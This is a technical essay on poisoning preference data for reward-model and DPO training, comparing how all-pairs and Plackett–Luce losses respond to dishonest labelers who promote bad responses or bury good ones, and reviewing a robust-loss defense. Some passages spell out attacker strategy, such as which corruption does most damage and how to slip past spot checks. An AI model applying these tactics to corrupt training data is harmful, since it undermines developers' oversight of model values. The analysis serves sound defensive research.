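An attacker who cheats less often is much harder to find. With lists of nine, promoting a response in one ranking out of ten lowers the labeler's agreement by only one point but still produces about 660 wrong pairs. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many repeated judgments, so the same standard would require 2,000 repeated rankings of nine instead of 20. This labeler supplied only 825, so repeating all of them wouldn't be enough.

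Spot checks on individual rankings don't solve this either. If a second person redoes one ranking in ten, chosen at random, there is a 59% chance that none of an attacker's five corrupt rankings is checked. Five rankings are a negligible share of 33,000, but they would matter more if they all concerned a narrow topic with only 50 rankings in the dataset, where they would make up 10%.

Even a second look may not settle the matter, because honest people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had called one answer much better in the first session, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This was a small study of personal taste, but it suggests that one reversed pair is weak evidence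 that a labeler is dishonest, though a response that moves from last place to first is stronger evidence.

Developers can collect other clues that a ranking is corrupted. OpenAI's labelers rated each response from 1 to 7 before ranking them, so software could flag a ranking that contradicts the labeler's ratings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required annotators to write a short reason for each choice between two reports, and flagged any pair that took less than three minutes. These checks work well against careless labelers, but a dishonest labeler can evade them by falsifying the ratings, inventing a reason and taking at least three minutes.

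### From long rankings to single pairs

Most published pipelines no longer ask people for long rankings. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert says the most common method is to have people mark on a scale which response they prefer and by how much. His examples compare two responses, and developers usually reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. He also says that collecting human preference data is among the least transparent parts of the process, so some companies may still use long rankings privately.

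Soon after InstructGPT, reward model training began to use rankings of fewer responses. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) compared two responses at a time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) added a third for some prompts, an edited version of the chosen response that ranked above both originals. A ranking of three responses has only three pairs, so one corrupted ranking could produce at most three corrupted training pairs.

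Recent projects mostly use the two-response format. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model trained on about 5.6 million pairwise human votes. An attacker would need about 56,000 dishonest votes to corrupt 1% of that data, but only about 330 reversed rankings to corrupt 1% of a dataset the size of InstructGPT's. *Thomson* (2026) also uses pairs of chosen and rejected completions, to train a research agent directly on preferences.

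*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* is a partial exception. Most prompts in its 2026 dataset have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. If the training code pairs the accepted response with each rejected one, an annotator who accepts the worst response corrupts two or three pairs.

Some research still uses rankings of about five responses. Ding and colleagues used role-play replies ranked by people, and Bao and colleagues derived their rankings from people's ratings. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models rather than training them, three annotators with doctorates independently ranked the reports for each task. They discussed any differences, and the researchers discarded cases that remained unresolved.

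In other projects, a model does the ranking. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) used an open reward model from the Skywork family to rank five responses per prompt. It describes keeping only the top and bottom responses as the traditional pairwise approach. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) also used Skywork scores to rank five responses. Of its 3,854 complete rankings, 11.52% contained an exact tie, partly because the scores had limited numerical precision. The researchers excluded those rankings.

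*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a version of the UltraFeedback dataset built with a similar shortcut. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt, and the dataset's makers paired the best one with a random choice from the other three. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collects no new preference labels and takes its rewards from an existing Skywork model.

If labelers compared only two responses at a time, one dishonest labeler out of 40 could still flip 2.5% of the pairs, but each dishonest act would flip only one pair. The number of dishonest people matters less when a model does the ranking. A scoring model that overrates one kind of response will place that kind too high in every ranking it produces, and several projects may use the same scoring model.

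## The same corrupted ranking under two losses

Training adjusts scores to reduce a loss, so the effect of a dishonest ranking depends on which loss the developer chooses. The counts so far leave this out by giving every flipped pair the same importance. Putting a bad response first does less damage under the Plackett–Luce loss than under the all-pairs loss, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Putting a good response last does about as much damage under either loss, and sometimes more under Plackett–Luce.

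### How the all-pairs loss responds to a flip

Suppose the honest ranking puts A above D, and let m be the reward model's current margin, s(A) − s(D). The Bradley–Terry loss for "A beats D" is log(1 + exp(−m)). If the attacker flips the pair, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(m)), and the difference is

log(1 + exp(m)) − log(1 + exp(−m)) = m

The flip raises the loss by exactly the score difference. If the model scores A three points above D, the flip adds 3. If it scores them nearly equally, the flip adds almost nothing. A dishonest ranking adds the sum of the score differences for the pairs it flips, which is a Kendall distance with each pair weighted by its score difference.

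The loss measures how badly a ranking fits the current scores, and its gradient determines how training changes them. Let the push on a response be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to its score, so that a positive push means training raises the score. If the model gives A a probability p of beating D, an honest label pushes A up by 1 − p and D down by 1 − p. The flipped label pushes D up by p and A down by p. Flipping the label therefore changes the push on D by p + (1 − p) = 1 and the push on A by −1. Because p cancels, a flip moves one unit of push from the honest winner to the honest loser, whatever the current scores.

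Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the single-flip version of this result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assumed a chatbot whose preferences are linear in fixed features, and stated that a similar identity holds for linear reward models. An attacker can use the result to calculate the effect of each flip before training starts and look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change.

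Rankings add a pattern to this. Suppose the reward model's score is θ · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of numbers describing response x and θ holds the parameters being trained. Flipping "A beats D" shifts the gradient of the log-likelihood (minus the loss) by φ(D) − φ(A). If the attacker moves D from last place to first among K responses, D gains a win over each of the others, and the shifts add up to

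K × (φ(D) − average of φ over the whole list)

The average includes D, so the promotion moves the parameters toward whatever sets D apart from the rest of the list. If D resembles the other responses except that it flatters the user, nearly all of the shift goes toward rewarding flattery. Ranking A, the best response, last instead gives a shift of K × (average − φ(A)), which moves the parameters away from whatever sets A apart.

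For any other order, the shift is the sum of each response's change in wins multiplied by its features. When A and D trade places in a list of four, B and C keep their win totals, so their features don't contribute. The shift is 3 × (φ(D) − φ(A)), even though the attacker flipped five pairs.

In a full neural network, the features change during training, so an attacker can't rely on a single calculation of how the parameters will shift. Each flip still changes the gradient with respect to the scores by one unit.

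### How the Plackett–Luce loss responds

At each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking, let a response's share be the model's probability that the labeler picks it next. Differentiating the loss with respect to one response's score gives

push = 1 − (sum of the response's shares at every stage where it is still in play)

The 1 is there because the labeler chooses each response exactly once. The stage at which the labeler chooses it counts toward the sum.

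A response in first place is included in only the first stage, so its push is 1 minus its share at that stage, which can't exceed 1 however bad the response is. A response in last place is included in all K stages. It is the only response left at the final stage, so its share there is 1, which cancels the 1 at the front of the formula. Its push is therefore minus the sum of its shares over the first K−1 stages. If the model scores the response far above the others, each of those shares is close to 1, so the push approaches −(K−1).

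Under the all-pairs loss, both pushes can approach K−1 in size, because a clearly bad response ranked first has K−1 unlikely wins and a clearly good response ranked last has K−1 unlikely losses.

The difference comes from how many unlikely events the ranking contains under each loss. Under Plackett–Luce, a promotion is one unlikely choice followed by an honest ranking of the remaining responses, while a burial is up to K−1 unlikely choices in a row, because the labeler passes over the best response each time.

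We can also write the Plackett–Luce gradient as a set of weighted pairs, as Zhu and colleagues do in their proofs. At each stage, the chosen response is the winner in a pair with each other remaining response, and each pair's weight is the loser's share. The weights at each stage add up to less than 1, so the total pair weight for a ranking of K responses stays below K−1. Under the summed all-pairs loss, that total can approach K(K−1)/2. For nine responses, the limits are 8 and 36.

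These weights depend on the current scores, so the effect of a corrupted ranking changes during training. An attacker can't calculate that effect in advance without predicting those scores.

### Four responses with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1

Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which agrees with the honest ranking. The weights are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37.

The all-pairs calculation depends only on the margins. Promoting D flips margins of 3, 2 and 1, and burying A flips margins of 1, 2 and 3, so the flipped margins add up to 6 in both cases.

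The Plackett–Luce loss is the sum of the logarithms of the stage totals minus the sum of the scores. The scores add up to 2 in every order, so the order affects the loss only through the stage totals.

| Stage | Total weight in play, honest order | Total weight in play, D promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.48 | 11.48 |
| 2 | 4.09 | 11.11 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

From the second stage on, each total in the right-hand column is e times the one beside it, so its logarithm is larger by 1. The promotion therefore adds exactly 3 to the loss. The same method gives the other Plackett–Luce figures below. The honest ranking has a loss of 1.24 under all-pairs and 1.16 under Plackett–Luce, and the table shows how much each dishonest ranking adds.

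| Submitted order | Flipped pairs | Rise in all-pairs loss | Rise in Plackett–Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B > A > C > D (top two swapped) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| D > A > B > C (promotion) | 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| B > C > D > A (burial) | 3 | 6 | 5.5 |
| D > B > C > A (A and D trade places) | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| D > C > B > A (full reversal) | 6 | 10 | 6.0 |

The promotion and the burial raise the all-pairs loss by the same amount, but the burial raises the Plackett–Luce loss nearly twice as much as the promotion does. Once A is at the bottom, reversing the order of the other three adds only 0.5 to the Plackett–Luce loss.

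The Plackett–Luce figure is lower in every row except the honest ranking, where the two figures are equal. If two neighbors have weights a and b, with a larger, and everything ranked below them has total weight R, swapping them adds log((a + R)/(b + R)) to the Plackett–Luce loss. The same swap adds the margin, log(a/b), to the summed all-pairs loss. The Plackett–Luce increase is smaller unless R is zero, which happens only in the last two places. An attacker can reach any order through neighbor swaps, one for each flipped pair, so the Plackett–Luce loss never rises by more than the summed all-pairs loss. This holds for any list length, provided that the model's scores agree with the honest ranking.

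Under this formula, the increase in loss also depends on where the swap occurs. Each pair of neighbors here is one point apart, but swapping the top two adds 0.76 to the loss, swapping the middle two adds 0.81, and swapping the bottom two adds 1.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that the Plackett–Luce loss is always highest when the responses are ranked from lowest score to highest, which here is the full reversal. The reversal also gives the highest all-pairs loss, because it flips every positive margin. But it isn't necessarily the best order for an attacker who wants to promote one response. D gets the same push from a reversal as from a promotion, because it is ranked first either way.

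The pushes on A and D make the attacker's options clearer.

| Submitted order | All-pairs push on A | All-pairs push on D | Plackett–Luce push on A | Plackett–Luce push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.44 | −0.44 | +0.36 | −0.39 |
| D promoted | −0.56 | +2.56 | −0.31 | +0.97 |
| A buried | −2.56 | +0.56 | −2.44 | +0.88 |

Under Plackett–Luce, burying A raises D's score almost as much as promoting D does, because the last real choice in B > C > D > A is D over A, to which the model assigns a very low probability. If the developer uses this loss, an attacker who wants D to outscore A should bury A, since that changes the gap between them more than promoting D does. Under the all-pairs loss, the two attacks change the gap equally.

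### Equal scores and the effect of averaging

An untrained reward model may give all the responses about the same score. If the scores are exactly equal, every order has the same loss, so no dishonest ranking can raise it. The pushes still differ by place, and these are the values for a list of four:

| Place in the submitted ranking | All-pairs push | Plackett–Luce push |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1.5 | +0.75 |
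| Second | +0.5 | +0.42 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Fourth | −1.5 | −1.08 |

Under all-pairs, every win adds half a unit and every loss subtracts half a unit, so the places are evenly spaced. Under Plackett–Luce, the first-place response gets 1 − 1/4, the second-place response gets 1 − 1/4 − 1/3, and so on, so the gap between third and fourth place is three times the gap between first and second.

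The swing of a promotion is the promoted response's push in first place minus its push in last place. Under the all-pairs loss, the swing is K−1, because the response wins K−1 pairs it should have lost. Under the Plackett–Luce loss, the push is 1 − 1/K in first place and 1 − H_K in last place, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The swing is therefore H_K − 1/K, which grows much more slowly than K−1.

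These figures are for summed losses. OpenAI divided each ranking's all-pairs loss by its number of pairs, K(K−1)/2, which reduces the swing to 2/K.

| Responses in the list | All-pairs, summed | All-pairs, averaged over pairs | Plackett–Luce, summed over choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.29 | 2.45 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.22 | 2.72 |

For a promotion among nine responses, the swing under the summed all-pairs loss is about three times the swing under Plackett–Luce. If the developer averages the all-pairs loss instead, the swing is only about a twelfth of the Plackett–Luce swing. Averaging also reverses the comparison in the four-response example, where the all-pairs loss divided by six pairs rises by 1 for the promotion and 1.67 for the reversal, compared with 3 and 6 for Plackett–Luce.

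Neither comparison settles which loss is more robust. If all lists have the same length, averaging multiplies the gradient of every ranking, honest or corrupted, by the same constant, which a developer could also achieve by changing the learning rate. The swing also equals the difference between the pushes that an honest ranking gives its first and last responses, so a model trained with a small-swing loss learns just as slowly from honest labelers.

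Averaging does matter when lists differ in length, as the InstructGPT figures showed. Going from four responses to nine multiplies a promotion's swing by 2.7 under summed all-pairs and 0.44 under averaged all-pairs, with Plackett–Luce in between at 1.5. An attacker facing Plackett–Luce would therefore prefer long lists, at least while the scores are close together.

### The effect on the final scores

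A fairer test is to minimize each loss on the same corrupted data and compare the resulting scores. When the lists have equal length, averaging only multiplies the loss by a constant, which doesn't change the scores that minimize it.

Suppose labelers rank the same four responses a very large number of times. Three of the responses are equally good, and the fourth, D, is 3 points worse. Honest labelers follow the Plackett–Luce model, but 10% of the rankings come from attackers who put D first and order the other three honestly.

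For the all-pairs fit, we only need D's win rate. D beats any given rival in 4.7% of the honest rankings and in all of the dishonest ones, or 14.3% overall. The attack therefore shrinks D's score deficit from 3 points to log(0.857/0.143), or 1.79. The number of responses doesn't affect this result.

The Plackett–Luce fit gives D the score at which the pushes on D average to zero over all the rankings. Solving for that score numerically gives a deficit of 2.14 points. The same calculation works for a burial, where one response is 3 points better than the others and 10% of the rankings put it last.

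| Attack on 10% of the rankings | All-pairs, any list length | Plackett–Luce, four responses | Plackett–Luce, nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Promote the bad response | 1.79 | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| Bury the good response | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.52 |

Each entry is the remaining score gap between the unusual response and the rest, so a larger number means less damage. Plackett–Luce keeps more of this gap under promotions and less under burials, and both differences grow with list length. The final scores therefore show the same asymmetry as the gradients, though the disadvantage under burials is small for lists of four.

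A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, and its training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so these numbers are a guide to the direction of the effect and not a forecast for a particular system.

### What results on honest data leave open

The theory comparing the two losses mostly concerns uncorrupted rankings. In large samples, scores from the Plackett–Luce fit vary less from one dataset to another than scores from the pairwise fit. Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both fits converged, but Plackett–Luce had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine responses.

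Plackett–Luce has a modest advantage over the all-pairs loss when the responses are about equally good. The large-sample variance of the all-pairs scores then works out to be about 6% higher than under Plackett–Luce with four responses and 14% higher with nine. For smaller samples, the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues proved for Plackett–Luce gets worse as lists grow, while their all-pairs guarantee doesn't. They attribute this to a loose proof rather than a real weakness.

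A fit with low variance on honest data isn't necessarily robust to dishonest data. If an attacker controls a fixed share of the rankings, more data reduces the variance but not the bias the attacker causes, and the fit with lower variance can be the more biased of the two.

With four equally good responses and 1,000 honest rankings, the standard error of one response's score, measured against the list's average, is 0.035 under all-pairs and 0.034 under Plackett–Luce. If 10% of the rankings are corrupted to put that response last, its score falls by about 0.15 under all-pairs and 0.17 under Plackett–Luce. Both shifts are several times the standard error, and the larger one is under Plackett–Luce, the more efficient fit. If the corrupted rankings put the response first instead, its score rises by 0.15 under all-pairs and 0.12 under Plackett–Luce, so Plackett–Luce is then more robust. Which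 fit is more robust therefore depends on the direction of the corruption, which can't be inferred from their relative efficiency.

Labelers who answer honestly can still violate the assumptions behind an efficient fit. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied labelers who picked their favorite of four answers to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize: a concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. The reward model can score the concise answer higher even when a large majority prefers the informative style, because that majority splits its votes among three answers. If 70% prefer the informative style and split evenly, each informative answer gets about 23% of the votes and the concise answer gets 30%.

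This is only the first stage of Plackett–Luce. With full rankings, both losses would put the concise answer below the others in this example, because the majority would rank it last. But the failure shows how much a fit can depend on people choosing according to the model, which an attacker has no reason to do.

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) studied how much a system gains from longer rankings when it chooses which responses to show the labeler. Their algorithm picks the lists whose comparisons are most uncertain on average. They proved an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the list length, so lists four times as long halve the bound. Earlier guarantees for ranking feedback did not improve with length.

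The all-pairs loss performed better in the paper's experiments. Each parameter update takes more computation than under the Plackett–Luce loss, because a ranking contains more pairs than successive choices, but selecting the lists takes less. Selection under Plackett–Luce requires averaging over the rankings a labeler might return, while the all-pairs selection rule can be calculated directly. The paper's theory assumes honest rankings.

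*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compared the Plackett–Luce and all-pairs losses on three robot tasks and three list lengths, with five training runs for each setting, and found no clear difference in performance. The largest gap was on a button-pressing task with lists of five, where robots trained with Plackett–Luce succeeded 26% of the time and those trained with all-pairs 7%. Even this gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons, though with so few runs the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The rankings came from a vision-language model that makes mistakes, but they weren't deliberately corrupted.

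### Near-unanimous preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) come closer to the question of robustness in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. They studied how much a small change in one fitted probability alters the others, and found that the effect is largest when preferences are nearly unanimous.

In the paper's example, X beats Y in 99% of their comparisons in the data, and Y beats Z in 2% of theirs. One trained model predicts 99.99% for X over Y and another predicts 98.01%, while both predict 2% for Y over Z. Their predictions differ sharply for X over Z, a pair the data doesn't include. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model gives X a 99.5% chance of winning, although the paper prints 96%, and the second gives it 50%.

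Xu and Kankanhalli also trained a Llama 3 chatbot with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. Its preference on the pair missing from the data shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training data. Some of the large shifts fell outside the region the theory predicted, which they suggest may be due to the chatbot's existing biases or to difficulties in training.

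They proved that this sensitive region is smaller for Plackett–Luce rankings of three or more responses than for Bradley–Terry pairs, and concluded that longer rankings may improve robustness. But the proof compares the probability of an entire ranking with that of a single pair. When probability is spread over the 24 possible orders of four responses, each order's probability can change less. For the same reward model scores, both formulas give any pair the same probability, with the same sensitivity. The result therefore doesn't show that training with Plackett–Luce protects against dishonest labels.

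The finding about strong preferences matters for an attacker. Suppose 1% of the votes on a pair come from attackers who always choose the weaker response. If honest labelers split evenly, the fitted score difference changes by 0.02. If 99% of them prefer the stronger response, it changes by 0.70, about 35 times as much. Moving the worst response to the top of a ranking, or the best one to the bottom, flips the pairs on which honest labelers largely agree.

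## UltraFeedback with deliberately corrupted rankings

The calculations suggest that the Plackett–Luce loss is more robust than the all-pairs loss when an attacker promotes a bad response. Only one published experiment seems to come close to testing this on language models. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues corrupted rankings of four responses and trained Alibaba's Qwen models on them, using either a pairwise loss or Plackett–Luce. They then measured how well each model ranked responses. When the corruption promoted a bad response, the Plackett–Luce models usually did better, by margins that ranged from nothing to very large. But the pairwise models were trained on only one pair from each ranking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

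### The dataset and the two corruptions

The rankings came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI judgments. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four responses together, which made the scoring more consistent. The dataset has 340,025 comparison pairs, about 89% of the 383,802 that complete rankings of all four responses would produce. Ties probably account for most of the missing pairs.

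A "clean" label in this experiment is one that matches GPT-4's original judgment, and those judgments were already noisy. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave two responses the same score, and that its preferences matched human ones only 59–68% of the time. Removing the pairs that a separate reward model ranked differently from the label improved results on almost all benchmarks.

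Wu and colleagues corrupted either 40% or 100% of the training rankings, in one of two ways:

- A near-tie swap exchanges the two neighbors with the closest scores. This flips one of the six pairs, and if the two scores were equal it does no harm at all.
- A promotion moves a lower-ranked response to first place, which flips one, two or three pairs.

A corruption rate of 40% means that 40% of rankings are corrupted, but the share of flipped pairs is smaller. At that rate, near-tie swaps flip under 7% of the pairs. Promotions flip 13% if the promoted response is equally likely to come from second, third or last place, and 20% if it always comes from last.

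Wu and colleagues used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. To score a response, they divided the trained chatbot's probability of writing it by the original chatbot's, took the logarithm, and multiplied by a constant. They then sorted the four responses to each held-out prompt by score and compared the order with the uncorrupted ranking, using the Kendall correlation (τ). A τ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a τ of 0.33 means two-thirds of the pairs are in the right order.

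### Results for four models

| Model and loss | Clean | Near-tie swaps, 40% | Near-tie swaps, 100% | Promotions, 40% | Promotions, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pairwise | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.199 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Plackett–Luce | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, pairwise | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Plackett–Luce | 0.288 | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.119 |
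| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 0.333 | 0.365 | – | 0.138 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Plackett–Luce | 0.390 | 0.368 | – | 0.341 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, pairwise | 0.316 | 0.291 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B, Plackett–Luce | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.103 |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B. With promotions in 40% of the rankings, its τ fell from 0.333 to 0.138 under pairwise training, but only from 0.390 to 0.341 under Plackett–Luce. The share of pairs it ordered correctly fell from 66% to 57% under pairwise training and from 69% to 67% under Plackett–Luce.

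Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, does not show this pattern. The same corruption lowered its τ by 0.014 under pairwise training and by 0.041 under Plackett–Luce, although the pairwise model still finished with the lower τ. Across all four models, the drop in τ ranged from 0.037 to 0.049 under Plackett–Luce and from 0.014 to 0.195 under pairwise training, so an average over the four would mostly reflect one model.

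When every ranking contained a promotion, Plackett–Luce outperformed the other method by 0.06 to 0.08 for all three models tested, but both methods had lost most of the improvement they achieved with clean data.

Many of the smaller differences could be noise, since each setting has a single figure and no error bar. In the tuning results for the two smallest models, the share of prompts on which the model picked the right best response is always a multiple of 1/300, which suggests the test set had 300 prompts. The τ of a single list of four has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an average over 300 lists has a standard error of nearly 0.03. One configuration of Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clean labels, scored 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another. Under pairwise training, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.333 to 0.365 when 40% of its rankings contained near-tie swaps. Swapping labels shouldn't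 help, so the clean run may have turned out badly by chance.

The drop to 0.138 is far too big for the choice of test prompts to explain. It could still come from one bad training run, and repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether it did.

### One pair against a whole ranking

The pairwise baseline trained on one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, while Plackett–Luce trained on the full ranking of all four responses. This difference alone may explain why Plackett–Luce did better on clean data for three of the four models, and it also changes the effect of promoting a response in the ranking.

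The chosen response is normally the one ranked first, which is the position a promotion corrupts. The rejected response may be the one ranked last or a random choice from the other three, depending on the pipeline. The table shows what share of training pairs would be wrong if every ranking contained a promotion.

| Pairs taken from each ranking | Promoted response equally likely to be second, third or last | Promoted response always last |
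|---|---|---|
| All six | 33% | 50% |
| First place against last place | 33% | 100% |
| First place against a random other | 67% | 100% |

At a 40% corruption rate, these figures shrink to two-fifths of their size. If attackers always promote the worst response, 40% of the single-pair data and 20% of the all-pairs data would be wrong. A developer who used the all-pairs loss might therefore have done much better than the pairwise baseline here, but the experiment didn't include that method.

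The choice of pairs may also explain the results at 100%. When every ranking contains a promotion, the truly best response is never in first place, so it is never the chosen response. A full ranking still places it second, above the other responses that the attacker did not promote.

Full rankings can preserve the honest order even when every ranking is corrupted. Suppose labelers rank the same four responses many times, and an attacker moves the second, third or last response to first place equally often. Each pair still appears in its honest order two-thirds of the time, so both the all-pairs fit and the Plackett–Luce fit would recover the honest order of all four responses, though with smaller gaps between the scores. If the attacker always promoted the worst response, both fits would rank it first. The advantage of Plackett–Luce at 100% corruption could therefore come entirely from the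 extra pairs rather than from the loss.

Near-tie swaps have little effect on the single-pair data. Swapping neighbors in a list of four never reverses the pair between first and last place. It reverses a pair between first place and a random other response only when the top two trade places and the former winner is drawn as the rejected response. The steady pairwise result for Qwen2.5-7B under near-tie swaps is consistent with this.

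Because the promotions were also untargeted, they lift weak responses with various faults, and their errors don't accumulate across prompts as a consistent attacker's would. An attack on one narrow topic would barely change the average τ over general prompts. Even the lower corruption rate, 40%, is far above the 2.5% that one dishonest labeler in a team of 40 could reach.

### Early choices and late ones

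Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from promotions to the structure of the Plackett–Luce loss. A promotion corrupts the first choice, which the labeler makes from the whole list, whereas a near-tie swap leaves most of the order intact. In their view, early choices like the first dominate the likelihood.

This explains why a promotion does more harm than a swap, but it doesn't hold for every large error. The loss from each stage of the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, shows why.

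| Submitted order | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D (honest) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| D > A > B > C (promotion) | 3.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 4.16 |
| B > C > D > A (burial) | 1.44 | 2.17 | 3.05 | 6.66 |

The promotion's whole effect comes from the first choice, as it must if the explanation is right, while in the burial the last real choice contributes the most. The earlier derivation suggests that Plackett–Luce's advantage should reverse under burials. Wu and colleagues tested only promotions, which favor Plackett–Luce, so their results can't show whether it does.

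The number of flipped pairs explains some of the results as well as the early-choice explanation does. Near-tie swaps in every ranking flip 17% of the pairs, and promotions in 40% of the rankings flip between 13% and 20%. Under the early-choice explanation, the promotions should do more damage. But under Plackett–Luce, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.244 with the swaps and 0.243 with the promotions, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.322 and 0.321. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B did noticeably worse with the promotions, scoring 0.214 compared with 0.236 for the swaps, and that difference is within the noise.

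### Training against the worst ranking

The main purpose of the study was to propose a defense. It treats every observed ranking as possibly wrong and imagines an adversary who can move a share ρ of its probability to other rankings. The observed ranking starts with a probability of 1, so the adversary must leave it with at least 1 − ρ. To do the most damage, the adversary puts the rest on whichever ranking has the highest loss. This gives

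robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss of the observed ranking + ρ × loss of the worst ranking

As noted earlier, Wu and colleagues proved that the worst ranking is always the order from lowest score to highest, so the training code only has to sort the current scores instead of checking all K! possible orders of K responses. Their proof uses swaps of neighboring responses, like those in the previous section. Moving the lower-scoring of two neighbors ahead of the other always raises the loss, and repeating such swaps leads to the lowest-to-highest order from any starting point.

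In the four-response example, the worst order is D > C > B > A, with a loss of 7.16. If the observed ranking is uncorrupted and ρ is 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.16 + 0.05 × 7.16, or 1.46.

The second term grows as the scores spread out, so it penalizes confidence. When there are two responses and the label always favors the same one, the ordinary loss keeps widening the gap between their scores without limit, whereas the robust loss stops at a gap of log((1 − ρ)/ρ). That gap is 2.9 for a ρ of 0.05 and 2.2 for a ρ of 0.10.

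The defense does not detect corrupted rankings or weaken their direct effect on a promoted response. If an attacker promotes D, D is first in both the observed ranking and the worst ranking, so it gets the same upward push of 0.97 at any value of ρ. But the honest rankings' downward push on D weakens from 0.39 to 0.32 when ρ is 0.05. Any benefit must therefore be indirect, probably because limiting the score gaps makes it harder for the model to memorize individual bad rankings. This explanation fits Wu and colleagues' description of the method as a conservative regularizer.

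#### Gains and costs

Each cell shows τ under ordinary Plackett–Luce training, followed by τ with the defense at a ρ of 0.05.

| Model | Clean | Promotions, 40% | Promotions, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.251 → 0.249 | 0.214 → 0.232 | 0.051 → 0.082 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.288 → 0.276 | 0.243 → 0.251 | 0.119 → 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.390 → 0.380 | 0.341 → 0.356 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.362 → 0.347 | 0.321 → 0.329 | 0.103 → 0.146 |

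The defense improved τ in all 14 corrupted settings, including the seven with near-tie swaps, and lowered it in all four clean ones. Most of these gains are too small to trust individually, and the results aren't independent because the settings share models and test prompts. Still, chance seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The defense didn't fully reverse the effects of corruption. With promotions in every ranking, Qwen3-8B recovered to a τ of 0.146, compared with 0.362 on clean data.

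Performance on clean data fell by at most 0.015. On RewardBench, an outside test of whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, the average rose from 61.2 to 62.6 for Qwen3-0.6B and stayed at 62.0 for Qwen3-8B.

Doubling ρ to 0.10 removed most of the benefit, and the defense then beat ordinary Plackett–Luce in only five of the 14 corrupted settings. Larger values of ρ were much worse.

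| ρ | Qwen3-0.6B, clean | Qwen3-0.6B, near-tie swaps in 40% | Qwen2.5-0.5B, promotions in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.203 |
| 0.05 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.226 |
| 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 1.00 | −0.054 | −0.053 | −0.034 |

If ρ is 1, the observed ranking disappears from the formula and the loss is lowest when all responses have equal scores, so the model learns nothing about which response is better. A developer therefore shouldn't set ρ to the suspected poison rate. The small value worked better than 0.10 even when every ranking contained a promotion.

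Two existing defenses for pairwise DPO did worse than ordinary pairwise training under heavy corruption. TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO give more weight to the comparisons that the model currently gets most wrong, which helps when those comparisons are rare but legitimate. Corrupted comparisons also tend to have a high loss, so these methods can amplify their effect. With promotions in every ranking, Qwen3-8B scored −0.056 and −0.016 under the two methods, compared with 0.039 under ordinary pairwise training.

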